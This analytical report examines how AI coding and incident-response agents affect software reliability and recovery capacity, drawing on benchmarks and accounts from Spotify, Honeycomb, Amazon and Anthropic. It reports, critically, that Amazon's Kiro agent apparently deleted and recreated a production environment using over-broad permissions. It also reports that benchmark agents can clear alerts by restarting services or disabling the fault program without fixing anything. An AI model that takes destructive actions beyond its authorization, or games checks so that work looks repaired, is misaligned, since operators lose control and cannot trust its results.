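If an agent at the booking service publishes a file of guests' passport numbers, the service can take the file down but can't delete copies other people have made. It can replace a leaked password, but not a guest's date of birth. A bank may be able to return a mistaken payment if the recipient still has the money. A message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. When an agent deletes the only copy of some data, that data is lost. An agent that opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant can injure someone before an engineer closes the valve.

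Other changes are only partly reversible. paddo notes that companies can't roll back a mobile app once it is on customers' phones, and that correcting a web page at its source doesn't correct copies already stored elsewhere. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes showing users which of an agent's steps a rollback can't reverse, so they don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

Engineers can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. Railway did this with deletions, and the booking service could hold each refund for an hour. A delay helps only if it lasts longer than it takes to notice a mistake. An hour may be enough to catch a refund of €10,000 for a €100 room, but probably not to catch a correct amount sent to the wrong guest.

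When an action cannot be undone, how fast agents can safely work depends on preventing errors, not on recovery capacity. Suppose the booking service's agents pay 1,000 refunds a day and send one in 10,000 to a stranger who keeps the money. The company loses a refund every ten days, no matter how fast its responders are. If it accepts one such loss a year, its agents may pay only 10,000 refunds a year, or about 27 a day. To keep paying 1,000 a day, it would have to cut the error rate to one in 365,000. Stricter permissions, checks on the recipient's account or human approval might achieve that, but a faster rollback would not.

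## Who repairs the failures: engineers and incident-response agents

Engineers can undo most bad changes, but someone must first identify which one to undo and then clean up the remaining damage. Agents can multiply the number of changes within months, while the number of people who can repair the failures grows much more slowly. Whether repairs keep up therefore depends largely on whether agents can make them too.

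### Why adding responders takes time

When an alert goes off at the hotel-booking service, the on-call responder decides whether something is really wrong. If several alerts are active, she works out which ones have the same cause. She then looks at recent changes, chooses between a rollback and some other remedy, and checks whether the failures stop. In a serious outage, an incident commander coordinates the engineers and keeps managers and customer support informed. After the outage, the team still has to correct the underlying cause and write a postmortem.

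A new hire can't do most of this until she knows the system. Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running, argues in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, that senior responders have been through more outages than their colleagues but aren't smarter. He learned the company's systems by being on call alone for his first three months. *What Happens When Incident Response Doesn't Scale With Engineering?* (Halme, 2026) describes young companies in which a few experienced engineers know the whole system and step in when something breaks.

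Training new engineers also takes time from the experienced engineers who repair failures. Suppose the booking service makes 400 changes a week, so its repair team spends 60 of its 80 weekly hours on failures. If the team gives up ten hours a week to train a new engineer, the mean wait for a follow-up doubles from 18 hours to 36. The service would therefore do better to hire before its agents speed up.

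Putting many more engineers on call gives each of them less practice. At 200 changes a week, the booking service has about 260 failures a year. Six responders would each handle about 43 of them, but 60 would each handle about four, which is hardly enough to keep their skills up. Palcuie, who used to work at Google, adds that people in a small group have a strong motive to fix whatever keeps waking them up, whereas an engineer who is on call once a year does not.

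Long repairs also pass from one person to another. If the booking service's shifts last eight hours and repairs start at random times, a six-hour repair has a 75% chance of outlasting the shift in which it begins. On Palcuie's team, engineers in London hand over to the US West Coast at 6 p.m., and the incoming engineer may find 200 to 400 messages from the day.

Fatigue slows people down further. In *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time*, Donoghue says that Salesforce engineers woken at 3 a.m. had to interpret data from 10 to 15 tools within minutes.

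A busy team also has to deal with several failures at once. If it spends 75% of its hours on repairs, about three out of four new failures arrive while it is working on another one, and their symptoms can be hard to separate. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran three test applications with about six faults active at a time. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one of the faults.

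### Whether AI-written code is harder to repair

Responders would need even more time if AI-written code were harder to repair. Most of the evidence that it is harder to repair comes from companies that sell debugging and incident tools.

In July and August 2026, Undo, a debugging company, had 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed at large US and UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the results in October in LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers the same survey, so it is not separate evidence. InfoQ names Coleman Parkes as the research firm that ran the survey.

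Of these leaders, 81% said their organization had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis. They said that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before engineers fully understand it, and that engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

The 81% figure is a poor measure of risk. Suppose a large company has 13 incidents caused by changes in six months, and AI helped to write half of its changes. Even if those changes were no riskier than the rest, AI would almost certainly have contributed to at least one of the incidents. The debugging hours are also hard to interpret without a figure from before AI. An engineer who lets an agent write her code spends less time producing it, so debugging would take up a larger share of her week even if it took no longer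 than before.

PagerDuty's *Why Faster Recovery Beats Faster Shipping in the AI Era* (2026) calls for similar caution, because PagerDuty sells incident-response software. The company surveyed 1,000 decision-makers and senior developers in seven markets and reports that 73% of developers spend at least half their time on incident response. That would mean an average of at least 14.6 hours of a 40-hour week, which seems too high given that Undo's respondents put all debugging, including before release, at 16.9 hours. In another PagerDuty survey, 76% of organizations that had deployed AI agents believed that AI-driven complexity would soon outpace the people available to manage it, a forecast nobody has yet checked against what happened.

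Lightrun, which also has a commercial interest in the subject, commissioned a poll of 200 reliability and operations leaders about AI-written repairs. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* that 88% of their companies need two or three manual redeployments to confirm that such a repair works in production. At 12 minutes each, these redeployments would add 24 to 36 minutes to a fix-forward, while a rollback normally needs only one redeployment.

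None of these surveys compares repair times for AI-written and human-written code. Reock and Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, both expect engineers to know AI-written code less well. If it fails and they can't roll it back, they have to learn how it works during the outage.

### How an agent investigates an incident

Agents could relieve the shortage of responders, since they can start within seconds at any hour, and a company can run many copies at once. Vendors often sell an incident-response agent as an "AI SRE", after the job title site reliability engineer, and it works through much the same steps as a person. Datadog, a monitoring company, sells an agent that starts when an alert fires. It reads the alert, the team's written instructions and past investigations of the same alert, then runs queries across the system. It uses the results to generate several hypotheses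 and tests them against more data.

Suppose 5% of bookings start to fail at the booking service. The agent reads the error logs and finds that all the failing requests time out while waiting for room prices. It considers an overloaded database, a network fault and a recent change as possible causes. The database and the network look normal, but every failing request passed through servers that had received a shorter timeout setting ten minutes earlier. The agent proposes restoring the old setting. Depending on its permissions, it either makes the change immediately or waits for an engineer's approval first. It then checks that bookings succeed again.

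Some agents also write fixes. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, can investigate an incident with help from several copies of itself and open a pull request if the fix is clear, according to Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage*. STRATUS, the repair agent with an undo log, reverses its own commands if the service gets worse.

### How well agents do in tests

Researchers test these agents by deliberately breaking a running application. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 of these tests. Agents correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of the failures and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. The best agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 61% of its runs.

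Clark and colleagues took 34 of these problems from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as disk errors and overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. The table gives the share of runs without added disturbances in which an agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right.

| Agent | Model | AIOpsLab and ITBench problems | New kinds of failure |
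|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS | Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 10.3% |

The last column is imprecise because it comes from only 13 problems with three runs each. When the researchers added disturbances, which should make the problems harder, Claude Code's score on the new failures rose to 48.7%. Even so, every agent did much worse on the new failures than on the familiar ones.

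Scores on the original AIOpsLab and ITBench are less trustworthy, because an agent can find the program that causes the fault and switch it off. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, restarting services in a loop clears the alert without correcting anything. Benchmarks built on recorded data, such as OpenRCA, can test a diagnosis but not a repair, because the agent has no running system to repair.

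Agents can also end a failure without understanding it. In SREGym, they repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly, either by applying a familiar remedy or by trying again until something worked. Such repairs shorten the outage, but somebody still has to find the cause.

Overlapping failures are harder. In SRE-Marathon, about 60 faults arrived within an hour, and agents had to notice them from the alerts. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mainly for grouping alerts and locating faults. A simple rule-based program with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. When run with the Kimi K2.5 model, four of the methods left users of the test applications with 24% to 50% more errors and delays than if nobody had intervened.

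The test is deliberately extreme, and Tian and colleagues didn't run it with human responders for comparison. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it. An agent that needed 15 minutes would have received no credit for the repair, even though it would have halved the booking service's usual outage. One agent did better under lighter loads, handling 17% of faults from start to finish when it faced five per run, 7% with ten, and none with about 60. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so load may not explain the whole difference.

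*ORCA-Bench* tests only diagnosis, using 1,079 expert-validated incidents. The best models found the root cause only 25% of the time, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal, which built the benchmark with Cornell Tech and Columbia University, sells incident-response AI and so benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate.

Coroot, another vendor, argues that the model is no longer the hard part. It gave eleven models ready-made evidence about one incident. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified a network-delay experiment as the cause and recommended deleting the experiment and its schedule. Good evidence helps, but the test covered only one incident, which could be fixed by stopping the experiment that caused it. Clark and colleagues criticize such tests because they contain no real defect to repair.

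SREGym and SRE-Marathon used models well behind the strongest now available, so their scores probably understate what agents can do today. The drop on unfamiliar and overlapping failures is more worrying than the scores themselves, because teams most need help with those incidents.

### What Salesforce and Anthropic report

Donoghue, who runs incident response at Salesforce, reports that AI cut resolution time for the company's most common major incidents by about 70% to 80%. Some of these incidents, which Salesforce classes as Severity 2, used to last more than 12 hours. The agents gather evidence, compare it with normal levels, form hypotheses and run small checks, such as testing the steps a customer would take. They then prepare the repair, and a person starts it with a single click.

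The claim doesn't cover rare incidents, and Donoghue doesn't say how many incidents or which periods she compared. Salesforce also automated detection and the ranking of which customers to help first, so the agents' diagnoses may account for only part of the gain. Salesforce sells Agentforce, the product behind the system. Even a cut half as large, applied to every failure, would raise the booking service's harm limit from 269 changes a week to more than 400.

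Palcuie has an interest in praising Claude, since Anthropic makes it, but he says it does not fix the company's incidents. He does consider it better than any person at gathering evidence. One New Year's Eve, requests to a Claude model were failing with server errors. Claude traced the errors to a fault in image processing, then noticed that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images. It found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same pattern and concluded that the traffic was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and not called in the team that handles account abuse.

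Claude is much less reliable at telling a cause from an effect. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed. If they lose these results, they have to process the text again, so the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles when the errors appear. Claude kept mistaking this for a surge in demand and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could add the correction to its standing instructions, but he expects it to make similar mistakes elsewhere, and he thinks a new colleague would believe its diagnosis.

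InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) cites research, presented by J. Paul Reed, in which people performed much better with correct AI diagnoses than without AI, and much worse with wrong ones. Beth Adele Long, of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, cites the same talk in Salter (2026), *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool*, and says the loss from bad predictions is far larger than the gain from good ones.

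If a correct diagnosis saves a responder ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 25, the agent has to be right more than 71% of the time to save time on average. In SREGym, only Claude Code exceeded that threshold, at 72.6%, and only when no disturbances were added.

Long would therefore let agents read data during an incident but not change anything. That avoids the worst mistakes, but a person has to make every repair, so the number of responders still limits how many failures the team can handle. Letting agents perform only actions they can reverse, as STRATUS does, would reduce the team's workload more.

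Agents can already take over some of the work around repairing failures. Palcuie's team uses Claude to summarize a shift for the next engineer, which he calls the simplest gain. Claude also drafts postmortems, though it tends to name a single cause when there were several. The team tells it to leave a note for a person wherever it is unsure, and treats the postmortem as unofficial until someone has resolved every note.

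### Engineers who lose practice

If agents take over the routine incidents, engineers will mostly see the hard ones. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder (quoted in Forrester's *Beware The Automation Paradox*). She also reported a concern that automated systems were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

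Kalache (2026) applies her argument to software in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*. He predicts that agents will reduce average recovery time by resolving routine incidents quickly, but that complex incidents will take much longer to resolve because engineers will no longer know their systems well enough.

An average could easily hide this. Suppose nine out of ten failures at the booking service are routine and last 20 minutes, while the tenth lasts two hours, for an average of 30 minutes. If agents cut the routine ones to five minutes, the average falls to 16.5 minutes and the harm limit rises from 269 changes a week to 489. If the hard ones then last four hours because the engineers are out of practice, the average climbs back to 28.5 minutes and the harm limit drops to 283. The service would still report a slightly better average than before, although its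 worst outages had doubled.

Kalache offers a prediction rather than data, but there is some evidence both that engineers lose skill and that people still have to step in. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an Anthropic study in which developers who had used AI fell furthest behind on debugging questions. In a 2024 study of public incident reports involving automation, the VOID found that people had to intervene 75% of the time. The share is probably lower for failures in general, because companies rarely publish reports about problems that automation solved.

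If agents handled 90% of the booking service's 260 yearly failures, each of the six responders would have about four left to handle, the same number as if 60 people shared all 260. Doubling the number of changes would raise that to about nine hard failures each.

The usual reply is that engineers can practice in other ways. Kalache recommends simulated incidents and points to airline captains, who under US rules must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, including emergencies such as an engine failure during takeoff. His employer, Rootly, has partnered with Uptime Labs, which sells such simulations, but his reasoning is sound regardless. A two-hour exercise every month for six responders would take 144 hours a year. If agents handled 234 failures and saved only one hour of work on each, they would still save more time than the exercises took.

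Rehearsing failures doesn't guarantee the right response under pressure. Kalache also describes a TransAsia Airways flight on which one engine's propeller stopped providing thrust soon after takeoff. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures, and the aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

Bainbridge also recommended that operators regularly take control. If the booking service gave every fifth routine failure to a person, each responder would handle about 12 failures a year instead of four. The reassigned failures would take 20 minutes instead of five. This would raise the average from 16.5 minutes to 19.2 and lower the harm limit from 489 changes a week to 420, so the service could still make 400 changes a week.

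Practice would still matter if agents became much better than engineers at diagnosis, because an agent can also fail when it lacks access to a system or when nobody wrote down something the engineers know. Palcuie's example of such unwritten knowledge is the reason a team never tested its backup database. For pure diagnosis, practice may stop mattering, because an incident that a much better agent can't diagnose may be beyond any engineer as well.

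### When similar models write and repair the code

A repair agent may misunderstand a problem in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose a coding agent at the booking service assumes that a city charges its tourist tax per room, when the city charges it per guest. A repair agent built on the same model might make the same assumption, conclude that the tax calculation is correct and look for the fault elsewhere. Two investigators that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they missed the same faults.

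Engineers who repair their own code have this problem too. But engineers differ in what they misunderstand, while one model may write most of a company's changes and repeat the same error in many of them.

Using another company's model for repairs should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. The agents in SREGym ran on models from three companies, and all of them tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the failure. Sometimes they found evidence of the real cause and dismissed it because it didn't fit their explanation. When the researchers simulated disk errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. Because the researchers planted these faults, the results show habits the agents share, but not whether a model overlooks mistakes in its own code.

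A team can work around a shared misunderstanding by giving the repair agent evidence that doesn't come from the code, such as guests' complaints or the city's published tax table. The team can also roll back before anyone diagnoses the fault.

### When the model itself is down

A team that relies on agents for repairs also relies on the company that runs the model. Palcuie admits that Claude is down more often than anyone would like, and his team then has to repair it without its help. The incident-software company incident.io held an online event in October 2026, *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, and warned in its description that a model provider can also limit a customer's requests or change how a model behaves. Few teams have written instructions for such cases.

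If the model were unavailable 0.5% of the time and its outages were unrelated to the booking service's failures, the service would be without its repair agent for only one or two of its 260 failures a year. The risk is greater if the model and the service depend on the same cloud region, because one outage could then take down both the service and its repair agent. If the coding agents use the same provider, they stop too, so fewer new changes arrive while the team is short of help, but the latent defects already live remain.

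The service could arrange a second provider and keep its repair tools outside the systems they repair. It could also keep a rule-based program for common failures. The one in SRE-Marathon beat nearly every AI method, although it too repaired only 2.4% of the faults in time. Engineers would have to repair the rest by hand. To prepare, the service could run some of its monthly exercises with the agents switched off.

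## What companies found when they raised their output

Spotify, Honeycomb, Amazon and Anthropic have described failures that happened while their engineers were using AI heavily. Spotify and Honeycomb wrote at length about the effects of faster output. Amazon mostly responded to newspaper reports, and Anthropic explained why its models' answers had got worse.

### Spotify

Spotify runs nearly 3,000 services in production, and InfoQ reports that the number of changes it merges each month has more than doubled with AI-assisted development. Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology, explains in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that a system called Fleet Management updates code across the company every day and merges most of the updates automatically once they pass safety checks. For over a year it has also handled more complex changes that agents write. The company's agent, Honk, runs on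 Claude and can build a changed program on several operating systems to check it, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*.

This year at Spotify, an automated upgrade of a dependency (a component that other code relies on) passed the checks but failed in production and affected users. Spotify is responding with stronger safeguards, more rollback capacity and a rule that automated changes go out during the working hours of the team that owns the service.

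Rollback capacity matters more for this kind of change than for an engineer's edit to one service. Suppose a bad upgrade reaches 600 services, and the deployment system can redeploy 20 at a time, with each batch taking 12 minutes. The rollback would take six hours, even if somebody found the cause immediately. If the system could redeploy 40 at a time, it would take three.

When changes are released only in working hours, people who know the service are awake to notice a failure, but there is less time to fit the changes in. If the hotel-booking service released its 400 weekly changes in 40 hours instead of 168, and each needed 31 minutes of observation, it would have about five unproven changes live at once instead of one.

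Spotify also lost some of its ability to recover because it had fewer spare servers, a problem unrelated to its own code. When a data-center region fails, the company moves the traffic to other regions, which need spare capacity to handle it. If three equal regions are running at 60% of capacity, losing one pushes the other two to 90%. At 70%, losing one pushes the others to 105%, and they overload. Singer writes that demand for AI has made computing capacity scarce across the industry, and that when Spotify moved traffic between regions earlier this year, users noticed problems that would once have been trivial. The company has since doubled its reserve at the edge of its network, where users' requests arrive, and accepts that less important services may have to go without capacity during a regional failure.

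The failure with the best public record is a delay to video podcasts on June 24, 2026. Spotify's systems for converting video ran out of capacity because a surge of new episodes coincided with a batch job, a quality improvement that made each episode slower to process, and a scheduling bug that cut throughput by about 10%. Spotify's *Content Ingestion & Podcast Video Incident Report* gives the times in UTC:

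| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:30 | First internal alerts |
| 16:35 | Engineers stop the batch job |
| 17:31 | A podcast creator reports a problem |
| 17:34 | Further alerts go off and the formal response begins |
| 20:49 | Engineers deploy a fix for the scheduling bug |
| 01:02 the next day | The last queue clears |

About a third of those eleven and a half hours passed before the formal response began. When their episodes didn't appear, some creators uploaded them again, which made the queue longer. Spotify increased its conversion capacity by about 67% and now sends alerts earlier.

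Singer denies that poor AI code is behind the company's problems and blames the pace of change. His account of the mobile app shows how pace could cause trouble even when each release looks healthy, because small defects add up. If each of 50 releases made the app start 0.5% more slowly, startup would end up 28% slower, and rolling back any one release would not help much.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, is less forgiving of Spotify. In *The Pulse* he describes three outages in five weeks on days when he was publishing his podcast, after eighteen months without a major problem. Spotify told him that the first came from a new validation signal that its engineers had not connected to the publishing step, so at least one was caused by an ordinary bad change. He also found that Spotify's original account of the June 24 timeline had played down customers' reports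 of the problem, which came before the alerts that started the response. Spotify corrected the timeline after he complained.

Orosz concludes that Spotify's leaders have put AI adoption ahead of reliability, although Singer told him in March that reliability was a much higher priority. Orosz's main evidence is that the outages came while Spotify was promoting its use of AI, including a claim that AI assists with 73% of its pull requests. That doesn't show that AI wrote the faulty code. Singer's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require failure rates from before and after the increase.

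### Honeycomb

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, asked its staff in August 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that merged pull requests grew about 2.5-fold. The title refers to the busiest weekdays, which went from about 30 merges to about 74. The average weekday in June 2026 had 41.9 merges. AI contributed to at least 82.6% of the new lines of code that month, and one agent produced 8.4% of the merges with nobody involved between the request and the review.

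The company's follow-up, *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, describes a typical workday with 12 to 14 deployments carrying about 70 pull requests. Engineers revert one to three of those pull requests, or 1.4% to 4.3%. If each revert belongs to a different deployment, between 7% (one in 14) and 25% (three in 12) of deployments contain a reverted change. DORA's top group in 2024 had a change failure rate of 5%, so Honeycomb looks better than that group when reverts are counted per pull request and worse when they are counted per deployment. The per-deployment comparison is fairer because DORA counts that way, although some reverts may undo changes that never harmed a user.

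The lower range also somewhat understates the revert rate because it is based on a peak of 70 pull requests. With one to three reverts on an average June weekday, the rate would be 2.4% to 7.2%.

Once an hour, Honeycomb releases every change that has become ready since the last deployment, in what it calls a deploy train. If a change that went out at 10:00 turns out to be bad at 10:40, engineers can put the revert on the 11:00 train. By then every user has had the fault for an hour, because the train delivers each change to everyone. A change that broke all requests would use 60 minutes of error budget, more than a 99.9% target allows in 30 days. The same change in a canary release to 5% of users would use three minutes over that hour.

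Recovering within an hour also depends on somebody noticing the fault in time. A fault that nobody sees until 11:05 stays live until noon unless engineers have another way to turn it off, so Honeycomb also uses feature flags.

Honeycomb recorded about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The last figure is 2.9 times the 2024 average, slightly more than the 2.5-fold growth in output. Honeycomb concludes that incidents have grown roughly in line with changes, and the counts are consistent with this. If incidents had grown exactly 2.5 times, the expected count would be 46, and there would be about an 18% chance of seeing 53 or more.

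The jump between the two quarters is harder to explain, because incidents rose by two-thirds while output stayed about level by the company's own adjusted estimate. Latent defects might explain some of the increase, since a change merged in March may not fail until May.

Honeycomb's main defense is that its incidents are mild. It had 2.9 times as many as before, so the average incident would have to do about a third as much harm for total harm to stay the same. As evidence, the company says it has had no spectacular AI failure, such as a deleted database. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if one incident in 200 were a disaster, a company would have a 65% chance of getting through the 85 incidents of those two quarters without one. Honeycomb adds that it is too early to know whether AI makes incidents less severe by helping with debugging. AI sometimes found the cause quickly,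 but at other times it misled engineers with a confident wrong answer.

The company no longer expects to keep the number of incidents from rising, so it wants to make each failure easy to contain. It is adding automated checks before release and plans to replace its hourly releases with batches that go out as soon as they can be verified. People still approve every pull request. The company admits that the extra incidents have strained the teams that handle them.

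Other companies might not be able to do the same. Honeycomb calls itself an outlier and cites a DX study of roughly 400 companies in which AI use rose by 65% but pull requests rose by only about 8%. Honeycomb had fast builds, feature flags and good monitoring before it sped up, and it reorganized its teams in the same months. It also sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in advising that nobody can skip monitoring.

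Intercom, a customer-service software company whose example Honeycomb followed, reports an even better result. Its downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployment frequency doubled, which would mean two-thirds less downtime per deployment. Honeycomb also reports that Intercom reverts 0.53% of AI-authored backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-authored ones. Honeycomb warns that AI may be getting the easier changes, leaving people with the ones most likely to fail.

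### Amazon

Amazon has pushed its engineers to adopt AI tools. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on the company's retail website in one week of March 2026, but gives no figure for how much more the engineers shipped. In the worst incident, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware.

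The dispute is about AI's part in these incidents and in an earlier one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The earlier incident, in December 2025, interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes that report at length. Amazon published replies to the newspaper about both the December incident and the later ones.

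| Subject | What the press reported | What Amazon replied |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the retail outages | A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents | One incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| New sign-off | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | The company introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
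| Cost Explorer | A 13-hour interruption after Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | A brief interruption in one of 39 regions, caused by misconfigured access controls |
| Number of AWS incidents | At least two linked to AI coding assistants, including the one at Cost Explorer | The claim of a second event is false |

The retail outage, the Cost Explorer interruption and the misconfigured access are therefore confirmed. The claim that Kiro decided to delete the environment comes from the newspaper's four unnamed sources, and the account of the senior sign-off comes from a briefing note that the newspaper saw. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the note's reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC reported a separate plan to add "controlled friction" to deployments that affect the most important parts of the retail site.

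Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In the one retail incident that Amazon ties to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The distinction between this and AI writing the bad code matters for prevention, although the newsletter Last Week in AWS makes fun of it. A rule requiring senior approval of AI-written code might not apply to a mistake an engineer makes on an agent's advice. Even if it did, a senior reviewer would catch the mistake only if she knew that the wiki was out of date.

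An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. That's true, but an agent with too much access can do a lot of damage before anyone checks what it is doing. Whatever Amazon thinks of the newspaper's explanation, it has tightened control over live systems by requiring peer review for production access.

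Amazon concedes that its systems let an engineering error in the retail incident have a broader impact than it should have. In terms of the harm limit, they exposed too many users to one mistake. Containing the mistake would have helped whether a person or an agent made it.

Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company gave no data that would let outsiders check. Layoffs could also explain the incidents. The company laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October and January, which may have left fewer people who knew how to keep the site running.

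### Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more pull requests per person per day as their use of Claude grew, according to figures O'Reilly cites. Orosz reports that by March 2026 Claude was generating around 80% of the company's code.

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse. On August 5 a routing error began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic on August 29 made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour on August 31. Engineers deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the error began.

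Two more faults went live on August 25. One was a misconfiguration that could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and engineers rolled it back after eight days. The other was a code change that exposed a latent bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Engineers rolled that change back after 10 days for one model and 18 for another.

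Most of the delay came before repair began. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its quality tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so it was hard to see that there were three. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on its live systems.

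Some users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving a worse model to save money, but the company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The postmortem doesn't attribute any of the faults to AI-written code, and the compiler bug was in software that Anthropic had not written. The 80% figure is from six months later, so it isn't evidence of who wrote the routing code.

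Anthropic also missed a much simpler fault on its own website. In March 2026, Orosz noticed that the Claude page displayed a text box before it finished loading a customer's subscription details. When the details loaded about a second later, the page erased whatever the customer had typed. By his account, this happened to every paying customer on every visit. His public complaint spread, and the bug was gone three days later.

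A text box losing its text causes no server error, so ordinary alerts would not have fired. A synthetic check that started typing as soon as the box appeared would have found the bug on the first try. Orosz assumes that Claude wrote much of the website, which is likely given its overall share of the company's code. But people have written bugs like this for as long as web pages have loaded in stages, so his case against the company's testing is stronger than his case against its code.

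### Comparing the four

| Company | Rise in output | Failure | Time before a full response | Time from then to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Merged changes more than doubled | Delayed video podcasts | 4 hours after the first alerts | 7.5 hours |
| Honeycomb | About 2.5 times as many pull requests | One to three reverts a day | – | Within the hour |
| Amazon | – | Six-hour retail outage | – | – |
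| Anthropic | 67% more pull requests per engineer | Misrouted requests | More than three weeks | About a week |

Honeycomb recovers quickly because its faults are ones that engineers can recognize quickly and simply revert. Spotify's delay in June and Anthropic's routing error were harder to recognize, and engineers had no quick rollback available once they found the cause. Spotify had to work through a backlog, and Anthropic had to correct its routing logic. A company could therefore release hourly, as Honeycomb does, and still take days to resolve a fault like Anthropic's.

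The companies also responded differently. Spotify expanded its rollback capacity, Honeycomb is trying to make each failure less disruptive, Amazon added peer review, and Anthropic improved detection. Only Spotify and Honeycomb treated recovery as something that had to grow with output. None of the four announced a general cut in the number of changes, although Spotify's working-hours rule restricts when automated changes can go out.

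Honeycomb's account shows that a company can merge 70 pull requests on a busy day and usually undo the bad ones within an hour. Spotify's shows that an automated change can pass every check and still hurt users. The four accounts can establish what is possible, but not how often either outcome occurs at other companies, because companies choose whether to publish.

Suppose 100 companies double their output, and 20 of them cope well while 80 struggle. If half of the successful companies write about it and only one in 20 of the others does, readers will see ten success stories and four accounts of trouble. They would conclude that 71% of companies cope, when the true figure is 20%. The bias can also run the other way, because reporters investigate outages at Amazon that millions of people notice but don't write about the weeks without one.

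Companies also choose which numbers to publish, and several things change at once. Honeycomb hired engineers and reorganized its teams while its output grew, and Spotify ran short of servers. The study of one company by He and colleagues is better evidence about cause and effect, because it had outside researchers and a comparison group.

The most believable parts of these accounts are the ones that make the company look worse. Honeycomb's incidents grew more slowly than its output in the first quarter, but the company then published the 53 incidents that undercut this favorable result. Spotify pointed out its own four-hour delay. Amazon's claim that AI tools don't make incidents more common is in its own interest, and without incident counts it deserves little weight either way.

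## Whether review, testing or recovery gives way first

Spotify and Honeycomb both decided to recover faster or contain failures better, but that doesn't prove that recovery was what limited them. A shortage of reviewers, build machines or ideas worth building could be a company's binding constraint instead.

### How to find the binding constraint

People usually find a bottleneck by looking for where work piles up. Suppose the hotel-booking service's reviewers have 100 hours a week and spend half an hour on each change, so they can approve 200 changes a week. If agents write 400 a week, the review queue visibly grows by 200 changes each week.

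A shortage of recovery capacity is harder to see, because changes don't wait for it. Merged changes pile up only if the team enforces its error budget and stops deploying. An organization that looks only at its pull requests will therefore tend to blame review, whether or not review is the limit.

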